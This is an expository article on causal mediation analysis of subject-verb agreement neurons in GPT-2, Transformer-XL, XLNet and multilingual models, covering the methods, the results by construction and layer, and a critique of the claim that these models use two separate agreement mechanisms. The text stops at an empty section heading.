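# Causal mediation analysis of subject-verb agreement neurons in language models

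## Agreement as a test case and the method of causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. It comes from epidemiology and the theory of causal inference. Since 2020 researchers have also used it to find out which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used the method to look for the neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet that make a present-tense English verb take the singular or plural form that matches its subject.

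### Agreement and attractors

Subject-verb agreement is simple in "the key is on the table" but harder in an example from Finlayson and colleagues, "The key to the cabinets is/\*are next to the coins", where the asterisk marks the ungrammatical form. The verb has to match "key", although the nearest noun is the plural "cabinets". A noun like "cabinets", which comes between or before the subject and verb and could lead to the wrong verb form, is called an attractor. A program that matches the verb to the most recent noun gets the first sentence right but the second wrong. To get both right, it has to identify the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence and not just on the order of its words. Checking a fixed number of preceding words is not enough either, since any number of words can come between subject and verb.

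Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a large-scale test. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and then predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The correct answer can be read off the verb in any present-tense sentence, so Wikipedia yielded about 1.35 million test problems without hand labelling. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, on this task. It erred on 0.83% of the problems. Most agreement in running text is easy, so that figure means little by itself. A version that received only the common nouns of each sentence erred on 4.2%.

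Linzen and colleagues call a noun between the subject and the verb an "attractor" if it has the opposite number from the subject. Sentences in which the last noun before the verb is an attractor make the test informative, because matching the verb to the most recent noun would fail on every one of them. On these sentences, the network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, the error rate was still only 17.6%.

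An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did far worse, with 6.78% errors overall and results below chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion parameters failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction is not enough to teach a network this part of grammar. But *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2018, LSTM language models without grammatical supervision had come close to human accuracy. Attractor sentences are still used as a test, in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) to measure agreement with invented nouns and in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) to compare models with human readers.

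### How a transformer arrives at a verb

GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from other tokens to each token as a weighted average, and a feed-forward block transforms the result at each token separately. Layer $l$ outputs a vector $h_{l,i}$ for token $i$. In the 2021 study, a neuron is one coordinate of that vector, $h_{l,i,k}$.

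In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. To predict the next word, the model projects the last token's final vector onto the vocabulary, which gives each vocabulary token a score, or logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. After "The key to the cabinets", whatever favours "is" over "are" must be in the final vector at "cabinets". The information that "key" is singular must therefore have reached that position.

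### What behavioural tests and probes leave open

Comparing the probability of "is" with that of "are" does not show how a network produces the verb form. The network could match the verb to the subject or take the shortcut of matching it to the first noun in the sentence, and both methods give "is" after "The key to the cabinets". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that results on a finite test set do not establish which mechanism produced them.

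Researchers have often studied the inside of a model with probing classifiers, or probes. They run sentences through the model, collect its internal vectors and train a separate, usually simple, classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that high accuracy is hard to interpret, because the probe may have memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by giving the words random labels, training the probe again and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. Non-linear probes often did well on the real labels but lost most of their lead after this subtraction.

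Even a probe that survives such a control shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. When Elazar and colleagues removed the directions their probes had found from a model's vectors, some properties that the probes had predicted very well turned out to matter little for the model's own predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. Replacing middle-layer vectors flipped the answer even though probes recovered little from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count, but replacing the vectors no longer changed the answer. To learn what a model uses, one has to change something inside it and observe the output.

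### Earlier interventions on LSTMs

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from the internal states of a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer. A probe on the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the network went on to choose the right verb, and 65% on sentences where the network chose the wrong one. This gap was already present at the subject, before any attractor appeared.

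So they stopped the network after the subject and measured how far the probe's prediction was from the correct number. They used the gradient of that error to shift the activations slightly in the direction that would reduce it, then ran the network on the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41 sentences. The second is 18 out of 369, which is stronger evidence. The correction requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a way to build a better model, but the result indicates that the network uses the features the probes had detected.

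Lakretz and colleagues studied individual units in the same LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested the network's subject-verb agreement on constructed sentences. Two units stood out, unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones.

| Example | Accuracy, intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small change |
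| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small change | 54.2% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | small change |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | small change | 82.0% |
| the boy greets | 100% | small change | small change |

A "small change" is a loss of less than 10%. Removing one unit reduced the network to roughly guessing when an attractor came between the subject and verb, but had little effect when the two were adjacent.

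How such a unit holds on to a number follows from the LSTM's update rule for its memory:

$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t$$

Here $C_t$ is the memory after word $t$, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old content stays and how much new content enters. To carry the subject's number past "cars", a unit needs $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0 until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, whose activity stays high from subject to verb and whose connections push the gates of both number units in these directions. Their evidence for this role is the unit's activity and connection weights. They tested its causal role only together with the other units that tracked sentence structure.

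The network handled short-distance agreement differently. Ten additional units encoded the number of the most recent noun, and zeroing them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than zeroing random sets of ten units did. The LSTM thus had a few specialised units for long-distance agreement and a more distributed code for agreement between neighbouring words. Finlayson and colleagues later compared their transformer results with this division.

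Setting a unit to zero shows whether the network needs it, but not how much of the effect of changing the subject from singular to plural passes through it. Mediation analysis defines that quantity precisely.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

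Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. $Y_x$ is the outcome under treatment, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient would take under treatment. With $E$ for the average over patients, the three effects are:

$$\mathrm{TE} = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The total effect (TE) compares treated with untreated patients and lets aspirin use vary. For the natural direct effect (NDE), each patient gets the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect (NIE), each patient goes without the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken on it. "Natural" means that the aspirin level is the patient's own rather than a dose the experimenter sets.

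Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and recovers only if both are present. The total effect of the drug is 1, since its interaction with aspirin turns illness into recovery. The direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

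These quantities are hard to obtain in medicine because researchers cannot leave a patient untreated and also observe how much aspirin that patient would have taken under treatment. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions that make it possible to estimate the effects anyway.

### Mediation inside a language model

This difficulty disappears with a neural network, because one can rerun the same sentence as often as needed and change any input or internal value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where the input text replaces the drug, a neuron or attention head replaces the aspirin, and the outcome is a ratio of two next-word probabilities. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit this work with popularizing causal methods in the study of neural networks.

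Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. For the prompt $u$ = "The nurse said that", the outcome $y(u)$ is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example these are 3.1% and 22.4%, which gives a ratio of 0.14. They then change "nurse" to "man", an intervention they call set-gender. The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

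$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The subscript "null" stands for the unchanged prompt. For a mediator $z$, the other two effects are:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

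To get the indirect effect of one neuron for this prompt, an experimenter runs the model on "The man said that" and records the neuron's activation at "man". The experimenter then runs the model on "The nurse said that", replaces the same neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and measures the new ratio at the end. Averaging the indirect effect over prompts gives the NIE.

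Vig and colleagues chose a relative measure because the ratios differ greatly from prompt to prompt. But the measure has a minimum of −1 and no upper limit, so a few extreme prompts can dominate an average. In GPT-2 small, the mean total effect was about 129 for professions with a female stereotype and 15 for those with a male one.

The main finding was that a small share of the model's components produced most of the effect. The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with continuations that fit one person or the other, and swapped the pronoun. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and changing 10 of them matched the effect of changing all 144. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the full neuron effect, and the neurons with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer. This is partly a result of the set-up,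 because the two prompts differ in a single word, the interventions took place at that word, and replacing its entire embedding is the same as replacing the word. The effects dropped steeply after the embeddings in GPT-2, but not in Transformer-XL or XLNet.

In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of all neurons, measured one at a time, summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together gave an effect of 112.3. Neurons work in combination, so the effect measured on one neuron can help to rank it against others, but it is not that neuron's share of the total.

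Finlayson and colleagues kept these definitions but changed the intervention. They switched the subject between singular and plural, where Vig and colleagues had replaced "nurse" with "man", and compared two forms of a verb instead of two pronouns. A large total effect suggests gender bias in the pronoun task but correct agreement in the verb task, because an unbiased model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", whereas a good model should strongly favour "is" after "The key to the cabinets".

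## What the 2021 study measured and found

### Constructions and models

A model can get a sentence from real text right just because the same words appeared together in its training data, so Finlayson and colleagues generated their test sentences instead. They started from templates that Lakretz and colleagues had written for the LSTM study, enlarged the vocabulary and added relative clauses, which gave six constructions. For each construction, they drew 300 prompts (sentence beginnings) at random from all possible combinations of nouns and verbs.

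| Construction | Example (subject in bold) | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The **athlete** confuses/\*confuse | nothing |
| Within an object relative clause | The friend (that) the **lawyers** like/\*likes | nothing, but an attractor comes earlier |
| Across one distractor | The **kids** gently admire/\*admires | one adverb |
| Across two distractors | The **father** openly and deliberately avoids/\*avoid | two adverbs |
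| Across a prepositional phrase | The **mother** behind the cars approves/\*approve | a phrase with an attractor |
| Across an object relative clause | The **farmer** (that) the parents love confuses/\*confuse | a clause with an attractor |

A distractor in this study is an adverb, which has no grammatical number. Finlayson and colleagues used both singular and plural attractors, and tested the relative clauses with and without "that". The examples with two adverbs and with a prepositional phrase both have three words between subject and verb, so comparing them shows whether the kind of words matters, apart from how many there are.

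Mueller, Xia and Linzen later translated some of these prompts into other languages for *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022). They kept only single-token subjects and verbs, partly because left-to-right models tend to give shorter sequences a higher probability. This limits the test to common words.

The main model was GPT-2 in five sizes, with 6, 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers and between 768 and 1,600 neurons per layer. The smallest, DistilGPT-2, is a compressed version of GPT-2. The other trained models were Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL has a similar training objective to GPT-2 but can use much more of the earlier text. XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in many orders, although in these tests it read from left to right like the others. Finlayson and colleagues also ran GPT-2 with random weights. Any effect in that version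 comes from the architecture, not from training.

### The ratio and the total effect

For a prompt $u$ with a singular subject and a verb $v$, the outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one:

$$y(u_{sg}, v) = \frac{p(v_{pl} \mid u_{sg})}{p(v_{sg} \mid u_{sg})}$$

A model that handles agreement well has a $y$ far below 1. The swap-number intervention changes "The athlete" to "The athletes" and keeps the fraction as it is, with "confuse" on top. Since "confuse" is now the right form, $y$ should rise far above 1. Had one started from the plural prompt, the same two probabilities would stand the other way up, so the value after the swap is $1/y(u_{pl}, v)$. The total effect then becomes:

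$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap-number}}(u_{sg}, v)}{y(u_{sg}, v)} - 1 = \frac{1}{y(u_{sg}, v)\; y(u_{pl}, v)} - 1$$

The result is the same whichever of the two prompts comes first.

To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose $y$ is 0.02 after "The athlete" and 0.01 after "The athletes". The total effect is $1/(0.02 \times 0.01) - 1 = 4{,}999$. Now suppose an experimenter leaves "The athlete" in place but gives one neuron the value it has for "The athletes", and $y$ rises from 0.02 to 0.03. The natural indirect effect of that neuron is $0.03/0.02 - 1 = 0.5$. The right form is still 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and the neuron would need an effect above 49 to make the wrong form more likely. The sign of the effect shows whether the neuron supports the right form (positive) or works against it (negative).

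The total effect does not measure accuracy. A model that gives the right form twice the probability of the wrong one on every prompt makes no mistakes, but its total effect is only 3. A model with a $y$ of 2 on the singular prompt and 0.0002 on the plural prompt has a total effect of 2,499, even though it gets the singular prompt wrong.

The mean is as sensitive to extreme prompts here as in the gender-bias study. If nine prompts have a total effect of 100 and a tenth has 50,000, the mean is 5,090, which is close to none of them. A difference between two constructions could therefore come from a few sentences. More recent studies average the logarithms instead, which in this example would give about 186 after converting back. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) do this for other grammatical patterns in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, and Yao, Boguraev and colleagues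 (2026) do it for agreement across a prepositional phrase in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. For pythia-1b, a model with openly available training checkpoints, the latter paper reports an average log ratio of 3.48, meaning the right form is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

The choice of measure may matter less for where in the model the effects appear. Vig and colleagues repeated their gender-bias analysis with three other measures and found broadly the same patterns across layers and heads, though the effects looked less concentrated in absolute terms.

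### Total effects by construction and model

In the two constructions where the verb directly follows its subject, the mean total effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 across sizes of GPT-2. With random weights, it was close to zero. Earlier measurements of gender bias in the same five trained models had given values of 97 to 225. Finlayson and colleagues expected the effect to be larger for agreement, because GPT-2's training directly rewards predicting the next token, which is usually the grammatical one.

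The researchers had also expected larger models to show larger effects, since larger models had chosen the right verb form more often in earlier tests. But the effects did not rise steadily with size. DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, the two smallest models, had the largest effects when adverbs came before the verb. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, tended to have the largest effects with attractors, except across plural relative clauses.

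Attractors between subject and verb lowered the total effect. Whether the attractor was singular or plural made little difference in prepositional phrases, but in relative clauses the effect was larger with a singular attractor. Leaving out "that" reduced the effect slightly when the relative clause stood between subject and verb. When the verb was inside the clause, leaving out "that" hardly changed the effect in most of the model sizes tested, but GPT-2 Medium favoured the right form more strongly without it. Finlayson and colleagues had no clear explanation for this, because the sentence is more ambiguous without "that".

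Adverbs between the subject and the verb raised the total effect, even though the added distance might be expected to make agreement harder. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Many kinds of words can follow "The kids", but after "The kids gently" a verb is likely. To check this, they compared the verbs' probabilities after zero, one and two adverbs. Both the right and the wrong form became more probable with each adverb, and the increases looked similar on a logarithmic scale. They took this as support for their explanation, because the same step on that scale is a larger gain in probability for the form that was already more likely.

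This argument has a gap, because the total effect depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the right form rises from 1% to 10% and the wrong form from 0.02% to 0.2%. The right form gains far more probability, but $y$ stays at 0.02. The total effect would rise only if the right form's probability grew by a larger factor than the wrong form's. The check supports the idea that adverbs signal that a verb is coming, but it doesn't explain why the ratio changed.

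XLNet's total effects were similar in size to GPT-2's except in sentences with relative clauses, while Transformer-XL's were much smaller. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that Transformer-XL's long context may lead it to spread probability over more words. This would lower the total effect only if it reduced the probability of the correct verb form by a larger proportion than that of the incorrect form.

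### Singular and plural subjects

The total effect combines the singular and the plural prompt in one number. To separate them, Finlayson and colleagues define the grammaticality margin $G$ as the inverse of $y$, which is how many times as likely the right form is as the wrong one. In the invented example, $G$ is 50 for "The athlete" and 100 for "The athletes". The two measures fit together simply:

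$$\mathrm{TE} + 1 = G(u_{sg}, v) \times G(u_{pl}, v)$$

Plural subjects had a higher margin than singular ones in every construction and with either kind of attractor. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may treat the plural verb as a default, as Jumelet and colleagues had found for an LSTM. In the English present tense, only the third person singular takes a special ending.

A constant preference for plural verbs would not change the total effect, because it multiplies the margin for plural subjects and divides the margin for singular ones by the same factor, leaving their product the same. Yao and colleagues observed an extreme preference for singular verbs early in training. After 512 training steps, their Pythia models still gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject was, and each model got both sentences in a pair right less than 2% of the time. By step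 2,000, the median accuracy of ten versions of the 410-million-parameter model was 96.9%.

Finlayson and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Medium, adverbs between the subject and verb changed the margin little, but a phrase or clause containing a noun lowered it, even when that noun matched the subject in number. Distance alone cannot account for the drop, because two adverbs joined by "and" put the verb as far from its subject as a prepositional phrase does. For a given subject, the margin was higher when the attractor had the same number.

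When the attractor came before the subject, its effect depended on whether it was singular or plural. With a singular attractor, as in "The friend that the lawyers like", the margins were only slightly below those for simple agreement. With a plural attractor, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", the margin fell sharply for singular subjects and rose sharply for plural ones. No other attractor construction gave a higher margin than simple agreement.

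### Layer profiles of the neurons

To find out where in the network these preferences arise, Finlayson and colleagues measured each neuron's indirect effect separately. They took the 5% of neurons with the highest effects in each layer, about 51 out of 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium, and plotted their average effect by layer, with the embedding as layer 0. Earlier probing work had found the most information about sentence structure in the upper-middle layers, so the team expected the effects to peak there.

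In GPT-2, how the effects changed across layers depended on whether the verb came directly after its subject. When it did, in simple agreement and within relative clauses, the effects kept increasing towards the last layer. In the other four constructions, they peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped steeply to zero at the top. These peaks were lower than those in the first two constructions, and a single adverb between subject and verb was enough to produce the two-peak pattern. Including or omitting "that" made no visible difference.

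Averaging effects over only the neurons with the highest effects inevitably inflates the average. When Finlayson and colleagues used all neurons instead of the top 5%, the curves were lower but had the same shape, so the selection doesn't explain it. With random weights, the effects were tiny, peaked at layer 0 and stayed near zero above it, so the increase towards the last layer and the upper-middle peak come from training.

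For a given construction, the profile had much the same shape in all five sizes of GPT-2. In the larger models, the highest effect in each layer was lower and the peaks spanned more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that small models concentrate agreement in fewer neurons with stronger effects.

The 2021 study intervened on one neuron at a time and left groups of neurons to future work. In the 2022 follow-up, Mueller and colleagues ranked the neurons of a 24-layer GPT-2 by their individual effects and changed them together in growing groups, adding 128 at a time. In simple agreement, it took 17.5% of the 25,600 neurons, or 4,480, to match the total effect. For gender bias in GPT-2 Small, about 4% had been enough. The joint effect grew until a quarter of the neurons had been changed and then fell back, since changing all of them amounts to changing the subject itself. Many of the remaining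 neurons must therefore work against the correct verb form, at least in combination with the others.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same two profiles in Transformer-XL, one when the subject and verb were adjacent and one when they were separated. In XLNet, all constructions had similar profiles, which approached zero in the last layer, as GPT-2's did when other words separated the subject and verb.

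Finlayson and colleagues had predicted this difference from the way XLNet is trained. Training on many orderings of a sentence's words should make a model less likely to treat neighbouring words as a special case. The successful prediction supports this idea, but the evidence comes from one model, which also uses a different attention mechanism. A stricter test would train two otherwise identical models, one with fixed and one with varying word order.

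### Attention heads

The results for attention heads were much less clear. Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each head in GPT-2 Small with the same swap-number intervention. Heads in the upper-middle layers had the largest effects, but positive and negative effects were about equally common in most constructions, and their sum was usually close to zero. Head 10-9 (layer 10, head 9) worked against the correct verb form in most constructions with separated subjects and verbs, but had no strong effect when the two were adjacent. Head 11-11 had the most consistently positive effect, but it was small. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these effects may be noise. For gender bias, by contrast, Vig and colleagues had found that a few heads in the middle layers dominated.

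Finlayson and colleagues then set each head to zero, which is closer to how Lakretz and colleagues had tested LSTM units. This produced a more regular pattern. Head 0-10, in the lowest layer, had a strong effect in every construction. It always attended to the second word of the prompt, and head 2-8 always attended to the fifth. The highest layers also contributed positively, except in sentences with adverbs, but no single head in those layers stood out.

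Finlayson and colleagues infer that the lower heads may depend on a word's position rather than its grammatical role. The two are hard to distinguish in their templates because the second word is the subject in every construction except the one within a relative clause, where the subject is the fifth word if the sentence includes "that". A head that attends to a fixed position would therefore attend to the subject in most of these prompts, but not in ordinary text.

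A recent experiment on the same model also found only a weak role for heads that look at the subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend only to another noun. If the model relied on these heads, then after "The flower by the bed is" it should favour "made", which fits the bed, over "blooming". A score of 0 meant the model behaved as if the other noun were the subject, and 1 meant it behaved as if the real subject were the only noun. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, still much closer to 1 than to 0. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of their simulations, so this result doesn't show that the four heads are special. On a second measure, which covers the whole vocabulary, random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations. The experiment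 tested the meaning of the word after the verb, not the verb's number, so it supports the 2021 result only indirectly.

In other models, single heads do stand out for agreement. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) replaced the output of each head in Gemma 2B at the last word before the verb. One head in layer 13 had by far the clearest role in carrying the subject's number there. Yao and colleagues likewise traced the main route for this information in the fully trained pythia-1b to one head.

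The contrast may come partly from what the experimenters replaced. Vig and colleagues, whose approach the 2021 study followed, intervened on attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each word. Changing "athlete" to "athletes" leaves the subject in the same place, so the weights may barely change even if the head passes on different content. Intervening on the weights would then miss a head that always attends to the subject and copies its number, but replacing the head's output would reveal it. The models also differ, so separating the two explanations would require running both interventions on the same model.

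## One agreement mechanism or two, and how far neurons are shared

Finlayson and colleagues concluded from the two different layer profiles in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL that these models have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent. They present this as an observation in their abstract, but write more cautiously in their results section that the profiles "may indicate" distinct mechanisms. They likened this to the division that Lakretz and colleagues had found in an LSTM, and attributed XLNet's single profile to its training on many word orders.

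### The position of the changed neuron

The two-mechanism conclusion depends on the word at which the researchers changed the neurons, which the 2021 paper does not specify. They probably changed them at the subject. The gender-bias study whose method they followed made its changes at the word that differed between the two prompts, and Mueller and colleagues refer in their 2022 follow-up to the subjects "on which we intervene".

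The results also suggest that the researchers changed neurons only at the subject. In sentences where other words separate the subject from the verb, the effects were high in layer 0 and zero in the last layer. The layer 0 effects must come from a change at the subject, because the singular and plural prompts have identical embeddings at every other word. If the researchers had also changed neurons at the last word of the prompt, there should have been effects in the last layer, because GPT-2 computes the verb's probability from that word's final vector.

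If this inference is right, a single mechanism could produce both profiles. Call the subject's position $s$, the last word's position $t$ and the last layer $L$. The scores for the next word are

$$\text{logits} = W h_{L,t}$$

where $W$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the vocabulary. After "The athlete", the subject is the last word, so $s = t$ and a change to the subject's vector in the last layer alters the scores directly. After "The mother behind the cars", a change at "mother" can affect the verb only if an attention head in a higher layer carries it to a later word. There are no heads above the last layer. The ratio $y$ therefore stays the same, and the indirect effect is $y/y - 1 = 0$ for every neuron, whatever mechanism the model uses.

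This would also explain why a single adverb changed the profile, and why agreement within a relative clause looked like simple agreement. In "The friend that the lawyers", as in simple agreement, the last word is the subject of the next verb. The explanation is also consistent with the upper-middle peak if the subject's number is encoded more and more strongly at the subject until attention heads copy it to later words, after which changing the subject's vector comes too late to affect the verb.

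Information moves similarly in BERT, a masked model that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that the encoding of the subject's number starts at the subject in the embedding layer and moves to the verb's position by the final layer.

GPT-2 may still have two mechanisms, but the drop to zero is not evidence for them. A better test would change neurons at the last word before the verb in every construction. If the effects then rose towards the last layer in all constructions, the choice of position would explain why the original profiles differed.

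XLNet's single profile may have a similar explanation. XLNet predicts a word from a separate vector at the missing word's own position, whereas GPT-2 uses the vector of the preceding word. So even in "The athlete confuses", the subject is not at the position that produces XLNet's prediction. Changing the subject's vector in the last layer should then have no effect in any construction, and XLNet's effects did approach zero there in all of them. This explains why the constructions look similar in the last layer but not why they look similar in lower layers, where training on many word orders could still be the reason.

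### Other languages and masked models

Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They used two multilingual models, XGLM (which reads from left to right) and mBERT (a version of BERT), and a masked model for each language. They tested simple agreement and agreement across a prepositional phrase or relative clause, with up to 200 sentences per construction.

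They found two layer profiles in every language, in both XGLM and the masked models. The masked models are the strongest evidence against explaining everything by position. They predict the verb at the blank, so the subject is never at the position that produces the prediction. If the researchers changed neurons at the subject, all the effects must be zero in the last layer, and the two profiles must differ lower down. The masked models resemble XLNet in this respect but still have two profiles, so the prediction position alone cannot explain why XLNet has only one.

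The two profiles could still come from a single mechanism. The model could encode the subject's number in the same way in all sentences, but use different heads to carry it over short and long distances. Mueller and colleagues consider two possibilities, a single mechanism whose output the model uses differently or two entirely separate mechanisms, and write that their findings "do not disambiguate between these possibilities".

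They tested a simpler explanation, that the neurons just respond to words that often occur together. They used pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", swapped the first words, and measured which neurons changed the relative probability of "cable" and "officer". They also tested typical properties, such as "red" for an apple, both next to the noun and at a distance, as in "The apple is". For each condition, they selected the 30 neurons with the highest effects across all layers.

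In English, the neurons for agreement had almost no overlap with those for word pairs and typical properties. The sets for different agreement constructions overlapped far more than chance would predict. Two random sets of 30 neurons in mBERT have about a 9% chance of sharing even one. The overlap supports at least a partly shared mechanism. But when the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, some of the neurons selected for the same construction changed. They acknowledge that the specific words used may account for a notable part of the overlap.

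Different languages shared fewer agreement neurons than different constructions within one language did. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was above chance but no higher for matching constructions than for different ones. In mBERT, the languages rarely shared agreement neurons.

Short and long distances also differed when the researchers changed neurons in groups. In English, XGLM's effect for simple agreement peaked after they had changed 16.5% of the neurons. Across a singular relative clause, almost every further group increased the effect, which suggests that most neurons contribute to long-distance agreement. In the LSTM, by contrast, a few units handled long distances, so this result weakens the parallel that Finlayson and colleagues had drawn. The comparison is loose, however, because Lakretz and colleagues had set the LSTM's units to zero.

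As in GPT-2, changing a subset of neurons could have a larger effect than changing the subject itself. For simple agreement in mBERT, the total effect was close to zero, but the joint effect of the best group was about 340. Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's output underestimate how sensitive masked models are to grammar, because many neurons weakly oppose the correct form and cancel out the ones that support it. However, intervening on such a group combines selected activations from one sentence with the remaining activations from another, which may put the network in a state that no real sentence would produce. A large effect therefore shows that the neurons can change the verb, but not that the model relies on them to this extent in ordinary text.

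### Overlap between constructions

Finlayson and colleagues also measured how many neurons the constructions share. For each construction, they took the same top 5% of neurons per layer as for the profiles and counted how many were also in the sets for other constructions. Two random selections of this size would share 5% of their neurons on average.

They wanted to know whether constructions with similar grammar have more neurons in common, so they built a table of expected similarities by hand. It compares constructions on seven features:

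- whether other words separate the subject and verb
- how many tokens come between them
- whether there is an adverb
- whether there is an attractor
- whether the attractor is singular or plural
- whether there is a relative clause
- whether there is a prepositional phrase

Most features add 1 to the difference between two constructions if their values differ, but the number of intervening tokens can add up to 2. The researchers doubled its weight because, with a maximum of 1, agreement within a relative clause came out as very similar to agreement across a phrase or clause, which they considered unintuitive. They converted the differences into similarities from 0 to 100, then added up the absolute differences between these similarities and the percentages of shared neurons over all pairs of constructions. A lower sum means a better match.

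| Model | Best-matching layer | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |
| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |

For comparison, the sum in DistilGPT-2 was 677 in the embedding layer, 510 in the best layer and 1,301 in the last, where the constructions shared almost no neurons. The match in GPT-2 Medium is therefore fairly good, but the researchers chose both the features and their weights, and they report the layer that fits best. The position of the subject could also contribute. Near the top of GPT-2, a neuron at the subject affects the verb directly when the two are adjacent, but only through the few remaining attention heads when they are not. Different neurons could therefore have the highest effects in the two cases even if the model encodes number the same way in both.

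The results for the other two models are harder to reconcile with the two-mechanism claim. XLNet's single profile suggested one mechanism for all constructions, so the overlap in neurons between constructions should have been high and even. But its constructions shared fewer neurons than those in the other models, with slightly more overlap among constructions with attractors. Transformer-XL had two profiles but generally more overlap between constructions than GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues take both XLNet results as signs that it handles agreement differently from the other models. But if constructions share fewer neurons in a model with one profile than in a model with two, the number of profiles doesn't reliably indicate the number of mechanisms.

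### Other types of agreement

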